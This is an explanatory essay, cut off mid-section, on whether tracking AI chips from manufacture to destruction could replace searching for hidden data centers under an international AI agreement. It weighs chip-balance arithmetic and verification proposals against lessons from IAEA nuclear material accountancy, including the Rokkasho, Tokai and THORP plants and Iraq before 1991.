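# Whether tracking every AI chip from the factory makes it unnecessary to search for hidden data centers

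## AI chips, declared sites and what is not declared

An AI chip is a high-end processor for training or running large AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data center GPUs and Google's TPUs. Developers train the leading AI models on clusters of thousands of these chips in data centers. Because the chips are expensive physical objects that very few factories can make, some researchers want to verify an international AI agreement by tracking them. Under this approach, called chip accounting, inspectors would count each chip as it leaves the factory and record where it is and who holds it until someone destroys it. If the system worked perfectly, no state could fill a secret data center without leaving a gap in the record, so its treaty partners would not have to search its territory for one. No one has yet run such a system on AI chips, so the case for it rests on argument and on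 experience from other fields, chiefly the control of nuclear material.

### Why an agreement has to know where the chips are

States could agree on many kinds of limits. One would cap the computation used to train a single model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule requiring developers to test future frontier models (those at the leading edge of capability) for how far they widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and to hold back mass deployment until they have dealt with any unmanageable risk. Either rule puts a government at a disadvantage if it complies and its rival cheats. Baker and colleagues think states may refuse to limit themselves unless they can check on each other. States would check the large-scale use of AI chips, meaning thousands of chips running for several months.

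In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe first locating the chips, then verifying that they are not doing anything the agreement forbids. In the second step, a data center keeps a log of what its chips have done, inspectors re-run part of the logged work to test the log, and the operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. This argument depends on a complete count of the chips, because an uncounted cluster could use all its chip-hours for a violation even if the logs everywhere else were accurate.

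Some arithmetic shows what one such cluster could do. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power exists and who uses it, listed Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run as of mid-2026, at about 5×10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 2×10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. Suppose a state hides 100,000 of them and gets a third of that peak out of each one:

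5×10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 2×10¹⁵ × ⅓) ≈ 7.5×10⁶ seconds, or about 87 days.

The hidden cluster could therefore match the largest run on that list in three months. It would not be enormous by current standards. Epoch AI's table of record holders lists a site with 100,000 H100s as the largest data center in the world in September 2024, and Cottier (2026) found in *Largest AI Data Center* that the record has doubled every seven months since. The chips would not have to be in one place, either. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training, in which chips in separate places train one model, could let sites of about 5,000 chips carry out a large run jointly. Twenty such sites would hold the same 100,000 chips.

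### One chip from design to disposal

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most AI chips. Broadcom has long been Google's partner on the TPU, and Marvell and Alchip support Amazon's Trainium, according to Epoch AI.

Nvidia designs AI chips but owns no fab, the kind of factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, so it sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that TSMC makes nearly all of the world's AI chips. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, with others in Arizona, Japan and Germany. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch the finest features onto the wafer and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Huawei's Ascend chips, about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025, are the exception. They now come from a separate manufacturing chain because United States export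 controls cut Huawei off from TSMC.

The fab produces a logic die, a bare piece of patterned silicon that cannot yet do useful AI work. The die still needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type that comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They ship the memory to TSMC, which mounts it beside the die on a shared base. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* therefore tracks logic wafers, packaging and memory. Each is a possible place for an inspector to count, though counts there might not catch every new chip.

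After packaging, more companies handle the chips. Server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro mount the packaged chips on boards and build the boards into servers and racks. One current Nvidia rack system holds 72 GPUs. The racks then go to data centers, sometimes through distributors and resellers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, with the rest spread among many smaller owners. It also estimates that smugglers had by then brought computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s into China.

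The chip then works for several years, though the industry disagrees about how many. In Epoch AI's data, the median gap between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years. After that, the chip can still run models or help train smaller ones, and its owner may keep, sell or scrap it. No small group of firms controls this last step the way TSMC controls the first. A chip that a company has written off as scrap may still work, so its record can be closed only when someone has confirmed that it was destroyed.

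### How much computing power there is

AI chips vary so much in computing power that a simple count of them is not very informative. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that draws on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, therefore converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of eight-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 has a ratio of about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. The measure is based on chips' specifications, and their actual performance can differ.

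By the end of 2025 the five large designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. The number of physical chips was coincidentally also about 20 million, because older, weaker chips offset newer, stronger ones. Roughly 16 million H100-equivalents were running then, if a chip takes one quarter to go into operation after sale. The total sold had tripled within the year, which implies output of about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025.

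The total has since grown substantially. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 came to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, based on the shares in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, and in October 2026 Epoch AI reported that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that growth rate, total sales would have reached a little over 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026, with some 26 million of them sold in the preceding twelve months. These two totals are extrapolations, but other recent figures are consistent with them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and that shipments of Google's TPUs alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. According to the same page, 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China,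 so an agreement between those two countries would cover most of the stock.

On these numbers, the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100s is about 0.25% of everything sold. Public estimates are far less precise than that. Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 either way from the central figure, and its sales totals leave out smaller chipmakers and do not subtract retired chips. Epoch AI infers chip numbers from revenue, but a treaty body would have to count chips one by one. It would also start with a large backlog of chips already sold, though their share of the total would shrink quickly, since more than half of all the computing power ever sold is less than about a year old.

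### Correct declarations and complete ones

Under an agreement of this kind, each state would report its data centers, chip stores and factories. Those are its declared sites, and any other site is undeclared. Suppose a state has eleven data centers but reports only ten, giving the correct address and chip count for each. Inspectors visit all ten, count the chips, and find that every entry matches. The declaration is correct because everything in it is true, but it is not complete because it omits a site the state had to report. More visits to the same ten buildings would not reveal the omission. Nuclear inspectors also distinguish correctness from completeness, and they too find completeness much harder to establish.

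A state could also cheat inside the ten data centers it has declared. Baker and colleagues split the task of detecting undeclared use of AI chips into two parts. The first is to verify that the use of known data centers is fully accounted for, so that no secret training run is hidden among the reported work. The second is to verify that no one has hidden data centers, or "large, decentralized collections of AI chips", that could be used for a violation. For the first part, they describe security features in the chips, taps on the network cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. Inspectors can use these only if they know where the chips are, which rules out an eleventh data center that nobody has reported. The choice between tracking chips and searching for sites therefore arises only for the second part.

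One way for inspectors to look for undeclared sites is to account for the chips. Suppose the chip registry, the database that holds each chip's identifier, owner and location, shows 500,000 chips delivered to the state, with none exported or destroyed since. If the ten declared sites hold only 450,000, inspectors can infer from the missing 50,000 that an eleventh site may exist and how large it could be, without anyone having seen it. But if those 50,000 chips never entered the registry, its total would match the count at the ten sites, and the comparison would not reveal the hidden cluster.

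Inspectors can also search for a hidden data center directly, by looking for its buildings, cooling equipment, power supply or staff. A search does not depend on the registry, so it can succeed where the registry is wrong. But if it finds nothing, the searchers may just have missed the site.

Epoch AI's catalogue of AI data centers shows how counting chips can complement searching for sites. Its researchers find sites through news reports, permits, company statements and satellite images. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the catalogue covered 46% of the AI computing power in operation, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. That share is modest given that few of the owners were trying to hide, although the researchers prioritize large and recent sites and so skip many small ones. Epoch AI calculates the share by comparing the sites it has found with its estimate of all the chips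 sold. Without that estimate, it would not know how much the catalogue was missing. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable than trying to detect secret data centers, though they advise doing both.

### Two kinds of search and two forms of the claim

A broad-area search looks for undeclared sites across a whole territory without a prior lead. In the United States or China, that means covering more than nine million square kilometres, and the search has to be repeated whenever someone could have built something new. A cued search looks at a particular place or organization because of a lead, such as a discrepancy in the records, a tip from a whistleblower or a report from an intelligence agency. Epoch AI's researchers did a small cued search in Mississippi. They had read in the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, so they looked through satellite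 images of the county and soon recognized the buildings, which resembled a site they already knew in Indiana.

A discrepancy is usually a poorer lead than that. It shows how many chips are missing and, if the registry is good, who held them last, but not where they are now. A cued search that starts with the last recorded owner may have to extend far from there.

The claim that chip accounting replaces searching has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, no search is needed once every AI chip has an unbroken chain of custody from the fab to its destruction. Records that account for every chip are enough to show that a state has no hidden cluster, and a state with missing chips must produce them or be in breach. In the weak form, accounting makes only the broad-area search unnecessary, and inspectors still search, but only when the records show a discrepancy. The strong form holds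 only if the unexplained chips are always too few to build anything that matters. The weak form can tolerate a larger gap for a time, provided the records show the gap and inspectors can locate the missing chips before they have served their purpose. Neither form would work against chips that never entered the records.

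## The argument that tracking chips can replace searching

The strong form of the claim rests on five premises:

1. A hidden data center needs AI chips.
2. The baseline inventory, the count of chips that exist on the day the accounting begins, includes every existing chip.
3. Inspectors record every new chip at the fab.
4. No recorded chip leaves its place without inspectors noticing.
5. Whatever slips through is too little to matter.

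The argument depends heavily on its last premise because nobody keeps perfect records of tens of millions of objects. If the inventory, the fab records and the monitoring of recorded chips were all perfect, no chips would be left over for a hidden data center, and the premise would be unnecessary. With the premise, the argument only has to show that few enough chips are missing, rather than none.

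### The chip balance

Inspectors would test a state's declarations with a balance:

hidden chips = baseline + production − verified present − verified destroyed

In symbols, H = B + P − V − D, where B is the baseline inventory, P is the number of chips made since, V is the number inspectors have confirmed at declared sites, and D is the number they have confirmed destroyed. For a single country, P is the number of chips delivered there minus the number exported.

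Suppose a state starts with 300,000 chips, receives 250,000 more and destroys 50,000. Inspectors find 500,000 at its declared sites, so the balance comes out even:

300,000 + 250,000 − 500,000 − 50,000 = 0

Now suppose the state actually owned 320,000 chips at the start and moved 20,000 of them to an unmarked warehouse before anyone counted. The inspectors use the same four numbers as before and again get zero, but the state has 20,000 hidden chips, the size of the error in the baseline. An error in any other term has the same effect. For example, 20,000 chips could have left a fab unrecorded, inspectors could have accepted 20,000 dummies as working chips, or the state could have kept 20,000 chips that it reported as melted.

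Let b be the number of chips missing from the baseline, p the unrecorded production, v the chips wrongly counted as present and d the chips wrongly counted as destroyed. Then:

true hidden chips = calculated hidden chips + b + p + v + d

An error in any term changes the result by the same amount. If inspectors missed 1% of a baseline of 40 million H100-equivalents, they would miss 400,000, four times the size of the hidden cluster in the earlier example. Honest mistakes partly cancel because some raise the result and others lower it, but a state that cheats will push every term in the same direction. Some honest mistakes also cause false alarms. If a company throws out a rack of dead servers without reporting it, the chips will appear to be missing, and inspectors will have to search for a hidden cluster that does not exist.

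The strong form of the argument therefore holds only if b + p + v + d stays below T, the smallest number of chips that would matter.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ran a rough version of this balance on public data. From Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million AI chips, they subtracted the 15.7 million that Epoch AI could trace to an owning company. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as an approximate upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

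This bound favors the case for tracking because it counts every chip with a known owner as found, even though a known owner can keep chips at an undeclared site. At the time, Epoch AI had identified the buildings that housed only 15% of the chips, or about 3 million. If only those count as verified, about 17 million remain unverified.

### Why count chips rather than look for buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips in a November 2024 appendix called "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers". They first argue that a hidden data center would be hard to spot. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes, and they cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. They think a state could probably disguise the extra cooling. Twenty such sites would need about 120 megawatts, which they consider difficult but feasible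 for a state to arrange covertly. They note that the US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

Later work on detection supports this argument. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably pick out data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, when nobody is trying to hide them. The figure comes from a single open-source image classifier, which found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Scher and Thiergart also cite a estimate that the computation chips perform per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After two years at that rate, a 10-megawatt site could hold about 25,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000, so a search that looks for power use or cooling misses more computing power each year.

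All this shows that searching is weak, but it doesn't show that counting chips works. Scher and Thiergart say that a state could hide a cluster of 5,000 chips if it already had them. The argument's other premises must address whether it could get them.

Their next argument is that AI chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate than data centers are. A rule that made states declare every data center above 5 megawatts would cover many that do nothing relevant, including some that run classified government networks. Inspectors who got inside would still have to look for AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80% of data center power went to work other than AI. That figure is now out of date. The AI computing power sold worldwide has grown about sixfold since the end of 2024, and although newer chips need less power for the same work, AI's share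 of data center power has almost certainly risen. A search of all large data centers would therefore waste less effort today, but inspecting classified sites would still be politically difficult.

The third argument is that AI chips come from few factories. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabs that matter for AI chips, against hundreds or thousands of data centers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a similar figure of fewer than two dozen plants able to make chips below 14 nanometres as of 2023. Production is still almost as concentrated, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, though Huawei's separate manufacturing chain means that inspecting TSMC and its suppliers would not be enough. These arguments explain why it is better to count chips than data centers, but they do not show that the count would be complete.

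### Every route to an undeclared site

The fullest attempt to show that a count could be complete is in an annex to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Baker, who also led the later *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, imagines an agreement under which states report the location and identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, as well as the machines that make the chips. States may keep the chips only in fabs, data centers, storage sites and facilities that destroy chips, or in transit between these for a limited time. Baker then lists the ways a state could get chips to an undeclared place and pairs each with checks, most of them adapted from nuclear arms control. Each route corresponds to an error in one term of the balance.

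| Route | Term it falsifies | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Under-report the output of declared machines | Production | Sensors on the machines or their power supply; records of material purchases; monitoring of everything that leaves the fab |
| Run undeclared machines in a declared fab | Production | Inspections for extra machines and secret rooms; purchase records; monitoring of what enters and leaves |
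| Build a secret fab | Production | Satellites and other intelligence; suppliers' sales records; challenge inspections |
| Remove chips from a data center or store | Verified present | Checks on a random sample of identifiers; video cameras |
| Remove chips in transit | Verified present | Video cameras during transport; random checks at data centers and stores |
| Keep chips that were due for destruction | Verified destroyed | Inspectors and cameras at the destruction; or a long wait beforehand, so that the chips are obsolete |

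A challenge inspection is a visit that inspectors demand in order to resolve a suspicion about a particular place.

In a footnote, Baker argues that the list is exhaustive because a chip at an undeclared place was either made secretly or moved there from a declared place. Secret production is impossible if a state has truthfully reported all its sites with chip-making machines, all the machines at those sites and how much they produce. And if every openly made chip has stayed where chips are allowed to be, none has been moved to an undeclared place.

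The reasoning holds for chips made after the agreement begins. It does not cover a chip that a company made and sold openly years earlier but that its owner never declared. Nobody made that chip in secret, and nobody moved it from a declared place, because it was never in one. Baker's footnote relies on the baseline premise that every chip was declared at some point, so the table has no row for the baseline.

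Baker combines accounting with ways to find chips that have already reached an undeclared site. The annex proposes satellite images, records of who buys data center equipment, and challenge inspections. Baker counts at least two layers of defense against each route to an undeclared site, at least two more against keeping or using chips there, and another from human sources such as interviews and tips, for a total of at least five. The layers covering the routes do not help with chips hidden before the baseline, which leaves three layers, mostly forms of searching.

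More layers help only to the extent that they fail independently. Five independent layers that each caught half of all attempts would together miss about 3%, but layers that depend on the same registry or inspectors can fail together. Baker judges that some of the layers would catch at least 90% of attempts, but calls the overall assessment tentative.

Random checks are one reason for this optimism, because inspectors can test a very large registry with a small sample. Baker gives a formula for the number of chips they would have to examine:

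n = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

Here N is the number of chips in the registry, M is the number missing from their recorded places, and p is the desired chance of picking at least one missing chip. If 100,000 of 40 million recorded chips are missing, inspectors need to check about 920 chips (n) for a 90% chance of picking a missing one. If only 10,000 are missing, they need to check about 9,200. According to Baker, even a registry of 2.5 billion chips would need only about 58,000 checks if 100,000 were missing. But inspectors draw the sample from identifiers in the registry, so the checks cannot find a chip that was never entered.

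Baker also warns that if inspectors accept a small gap at the fabs, another in transit and another at the data centers, the gaps together may be too large. Each part of the system therefore needs a stricter limit than the whole. Baker and colleagues later make the same point about declared and undeclared sites, because a violator could combine some unreported work in known data centers with a small hidden cluster. They suggest halving the threshold for each part to allow for this.

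### What the proposals keep besides chip accounting

Baker and colleagues, who go furthest in ranking the methods, group their main mechanisms into six layers. Each layer should be able to verify an agreement by itself if fully built, so each includes some way to deal with hidden data centers. In the chain-of-custody layer, inspectors would check the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps exempting people who hold only a few. The other layers are chips that block forbidden work, sealed servers that do the same, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

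Baker and colleagues put satellite images, open-source research and inspections for undeclared clusters on a separate list of 15 supplements. A method is a supplement if it covers too little on its own or if a state could clearly get around it even when inspectors use it well. Baker and colleagues could outline a plausible defense against every trick they had identified for evading the main mechanisms. Satellites and inspections failed this test because a state could put a data center underground or underwater, or divide the chips among many small sites. A chain of custody would still work in those cases, since a missing chip would leave a gap in the records wherever it went. It also needs less new technology than locked chips or servers.

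A data center is easier to hide in what looks like an ordinary industrial building than underwater, because deliveries and staff attract no attention there. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could in principle run 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater, but that the hands-on maintenance a large training run now requires would be extremely hard there. According to the paper, satellites would be good at spotting the construction of an underwater site if states also monitored the supply chain.

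Baker and colleagues see a similar benefit in combining methods. A state that put a data center underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience building underwater data centers, and someone at the company might reveal the project. Satellite monitoring would then have helped expose the site even though no satellite had photographed it. If states stopped that monitoring, the violator could build on land and involve fewer people.

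The ranking does not imply that searching is unnecessary. National intelligence, one of the six main layers, includes searching. Locked chips also depend on an initial search for the fabs and perhaps the older clusters, which Baker and colleagues expect would involve satellite images. They also concede that existing chips "would be a challenge" for the chain of custody.

None of these authors concludes that tracking chips makes searching unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart advise monitoring both chips and data centers, and say that watching data centers may even be sufficient for domestic regulation, where companies have less power to hide things. Baker's annex keeps satellites and challenge inspections to look for both hidden data centers and hidden fabs. States would have to search for secret fabs even to rely on chip tracking, because they can't be sure they have counted every chip produced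 unless they know no such fab exists. A fab is at least a much larger target than a 5,000-chip cluster.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later draft treaty, also combines tracking with searching. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. The coalition would find existing chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, monitoring of power use, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. It would then track new production to keep chips from escaping monitoring.

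Koopmanschap and Barten come closest to claiming that tracking can fully replace searching. They argue that if every new chip goes into a monitored facility, states need to search for hidden capacity only once, when they enter the agreement, because it cannot grow afterwards. But they consider this initial search the part of verification most likely to fail, and they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state makes an effort to conceal them. Their conclusion also assumes that the controls on new chips work in every country, and they leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

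### Which premises the objections target

The premise that a hidden data center needs AI chips depends on how the agreement defines an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart borrow the definition in US export controls, which the government has already had to revise. If developers learned to train large models on pooled gaming processors, a registry of data center chips would miss them. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice anyone collecting enough gaming processors to do this. *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2026 digest of Scher and Thiergart's work, raises a similar doubt about chips designed only to run models. These chips would be inefficient for training, if they worked at all, but a determined state might use them anyway.

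Those who propose chip tracking are least confident about accounting for chips sold before tracking began. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, judges new chips considerably easier to track than those already sold and distributed. This problem becomes less serious as older chips make up a smaller share of the total, provided that new production is under control.

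Recording every new chip depends on only a few plants being able to make them. *The Closing Window* warns that tracking would become much harder if production spread to more plants. It also considers a new manufacturing method that doesn't need a giant plant, but calls it speculative and unlikely soon. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any plant that inspectors cannot track. This would keep the record complete if the plant's host country agreed.

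The argument assumes that recorded chips stay in place, which smuggling calls into question. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers evaded export controls to bring more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. No inspector was tracking each chip from the fab, so the figure does not measure how well a registry would work, but it does show that buyers and middlemen can move chips in large numbers. A working registry should make this harder to conceal. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that if chips had to report their locations, the authorities would be alerted when a large number stopped reporting.

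The argument's last premise is that the untracked chips are too few to matter, which depends partly on what the agreement forbids. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes "Plan A", a proposal for joint US-Chinese regulation from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It would track 98.5% of chips in audited sites. On a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, the other 1.5% would be 600,000, enough for six clusters of 100,000. Spreading a training run over many hidden sites would waste some of that computing power, but 600,000 H100-equivalents would still be a lot. The draft treaty's limit is far stricter. About 200 H100s could pass its ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in 87 days at the speed assumed earlier for a hidden cluster.

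## What nuclear material accountancy can and cannot prove

Inspectors have long kept a balance of uranium and plutonium much like the chip balance. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to make any, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep the promise. Each state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency, declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it, and admits inspectors to verify the figures. The record of these agreements is the closest existing evidence of how chip accounting would work in practice.

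### The material balance

The IAEA divides nuclear sites into material balance areas. An area can be a whole plant or one part of it, as long as inspectors can determine how much material crosses its boundary and how much is inside. The operator takes stock, usually once a year, and compares the result with the records. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) calls any difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

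MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and has 570 kg left at the end. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 30 kg. Some of that may be powder stuck inside the equipment, some may have left in the waste, and some may be measurement error. Someone may also have stolen it. The balance gives the same 30 kg in every case. The IAEA lists "diversion into MUF" among the known ways to conceal a theft, in which a state removes material and lets the loss pass for measurement error.

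To judge whether a gap matters, the agency compares it with a significant quantity, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg, and for highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of uranium-235. According to Baker, some critics consider these amounts two to eight times too high. The agency also needs to detect a loss before anyone can turn the material into a weapon. It estimates that making bomb parts takes 7 to 10 days from plutonium metal and one to three months from spent reactor fuel. Its traditional goal is to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within a month, with a probability of 90 to 95% and a false alarm rate below 5%.

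### Measurement error at large plants

Plutonium is hardest to account for at reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel to extract it. Since the 1970s, the IAEA has expected a standard error of 1% when an operator closes the balance at such a plant. For the plant in the example, 1% of 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A MUF of 30 kg, nearly four bombs' worth, is less than half a standard error and would not justify an alarm.

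The loss that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. To keep false alarms to 5%, they can raise an alarm only when MUF exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which is about 132 kg here. If someone had really taken 132 kg, the alarm would go off only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

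smallest reliably detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × throughput = 3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg

With a measurement error of 1%, the smallest loss the operator could reliably detect is about 33 significant quantities of 8 kg each. If someone took one, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to about 6%. To detect that loss reliably, the operator would have to cut the measurement error to about 0.03%.

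The example closely matches Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) quotes Shirley Johnson, who once led the IAEA's safeguards project there. Johnson gives the same uncertainty of 80 kg, and has acknowledged that even an error of 0.7 or 0.8% would be far too large to meet the detection goal. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that the smallest reliably detectable loss at Rokkasho would be 246 kg. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) revisited Miller's argument and found that the expected error for such plants had not improved since.

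One remedy is to take stock more often. If the plant did so every week, only about 154 kg would pass through between checks, and the smallest reliably detectable loss would fall to about 5 kg. But a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, so operators have to estimate much of the material while it is still in the pipes and tanks. One system for doing this at Rokkasho had an error of 6%, according to Kuperman and colleagues. Weekly stocktaking is also better at catching a sudden theft than a slow one. A thief who took 8 kg over a year would remove about 150 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly standard error.

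The problem is less severe at small plants, because the error grows with throughput while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. An older safeguards study held by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that a well-designed plant handling 1,500 kg of plutonium a year could meet the detection goals, but that plants handling 8,000 to 10,000 kg would need additional capability. The IAEA supplements the material balance with seals on tanks, cameras and short-notice inspections, although cameras cannot cover every pipe and valve in a reprocessing plant.

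### What happened when the books did not balance

In January 2003 Japan disclosed that an older reprocessing plant in Tokai had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, which was 206 kg less than the spent fuel should have contained, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported at the time. The shortfall was about 2.9% of the expected total. A 1% measurement error would produce a standard error of about 71 kg even if every measurement had been wrong in the same direction, so ordinary measurement error was unlikely to explain the gap. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal cladding of the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay. The remaining 59 kg is within the expected error but is also more than seven significant quantities.

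The IAEA accepted that nobody had diverted any plutonium. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the agency had agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples of the liquid waste, and it expected the corrected figures to match its own data. Lyman doubts that Japan could know the amounts in the waste and cladding so precisely. The material balance is compatible with both views, so choosing between them depends on how far one trusts Japan's explanation.

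At a nearby plant that made plutonium fuel, the gap had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. The operator believed the plutonium was stuck inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it. But its instruments could measure the stuck material only to within about 15%, or about 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out that 8 kg or more was missing, a loss its deadline required it to detect within one month. The agency wanted the operator to cut the boxes open, but the operator refused until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American advocacy group, made the gap public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment, and by November 1996 had reduced the gap to less than 10 kg.

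Accounting did find one real loss, though slowly. At the THORP reprocessing plant in England, a broken pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium. Several of the plant's leak detectors were not working. The first warning came in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began, when safeguards staff noticed that the amounts shipped and received did not match. Staff took another month to find the leak.

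Kuperman and colleagues conclude from cases like these that the world should not build more such plants until safeguards improve. None of the cases involved a known theft, so they are weak evidence of how often states steal plutonium. But they show that an operator can cooperate, use some of the best instruments available and still be unable to show that a bomb's worth of material is where it should be.

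### Counting items

Uranium and plutonium are much easier to account for at most reactors and fuel stores, because they stay inside fuel assemblies, the sealed bundles of rods that go into a reactor. Inspectors can count the assemblies and read their serial numbers. The IAEA calls these sites item facilities and calls places like Rokkasho, where the material is loose or dissolved, bulk handling facilities.

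At a bulk facility, the IAEA expects material unaccounted for (MUF) to differ from zero because no measurement is exact. At an item facility, MUF should be exactly zero, and inspectors should investigate any other result as a sign of a problem, even if it turns out to be a clerical mistake. This is true however large the stock is, so MUF should be zero for a store with 10,000 assemblies as well as for one with 100.

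A correct count does not prove that every item is genuine. A state could replace stolen fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow assemblies from another site while inspectors are visiting. Inspectors therefore measure the radiation from a sample of assemblies, and may check several sites at short notice.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq showed how much nuclear work a country could hide while inspectors checked what it had declared. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared the nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, which the IAEA inspected twice a year. Before the 1991 Gulf War, these visits were the agency's only source of information about Iraq's nuclear activities, according to Thorne (1992), a former member of its postwar inspection team. Meanwhile Iraq was secretly pursuing several routes to a bomb, including electromagnetic isotope separation, which uses large magnets to enrich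 uranium. The United States had used the method in the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient.

In April 1991, after its defeat, Iraq gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material that included only what it had declared before the war. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Iraqis had buried most of the magnet equipment, dug it up again and driven it from site to site. The second inspection team tracked it to military camps but could not get in. While guards held the inspectors at the front gate of one camp, a convoy tried to leave by the back, and the inspectors photographed it as Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. The team had powers from the UN Security Council that went far beyond an ordinary safeguards agreement.

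Iraq also planned to make a weapon from the highly enriched uranium it had declared. Iraqi officials later admitted that they intended to take all of it after the routine inspection in November 1990 and have it ready for a weapon by April 1991, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Inspections were about six months apart, so the agency might not have noticed the uranium was missing until it was ready for use. The Iraqis never carried out the plan because allied bombing destroyed equipment they needed.

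National intelligence agencies, like the inspectors, missed most of Iraq's program, according to RMI's *Lessons from Iraq* (2017), an essay written soon after the war and later posted online. The essay credits a wartime defector with exposing the program. Searching and accounting had both failed, which suggests that inspectors should not depend on only one of them.

### The Additional Protocol and completeness

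The original safeguards agreements were not designed to find secret sites. Baker reports several explanations from experts. Negotiators assumed that national intelligence agencies would notice and report such sites, and that most states would find it too difficult to build a complete nuclear supply chain. States also worried about their sovereignty. The agreements did allow special inspections at undeclared places, but the IAEA rarely asked for one because states expected it to have credible evidence of a violation first. Jacques Baute, writing about Iraq in the agency's *Bulletin*, describes the reliance on declared material as a mistake of "the whole community".

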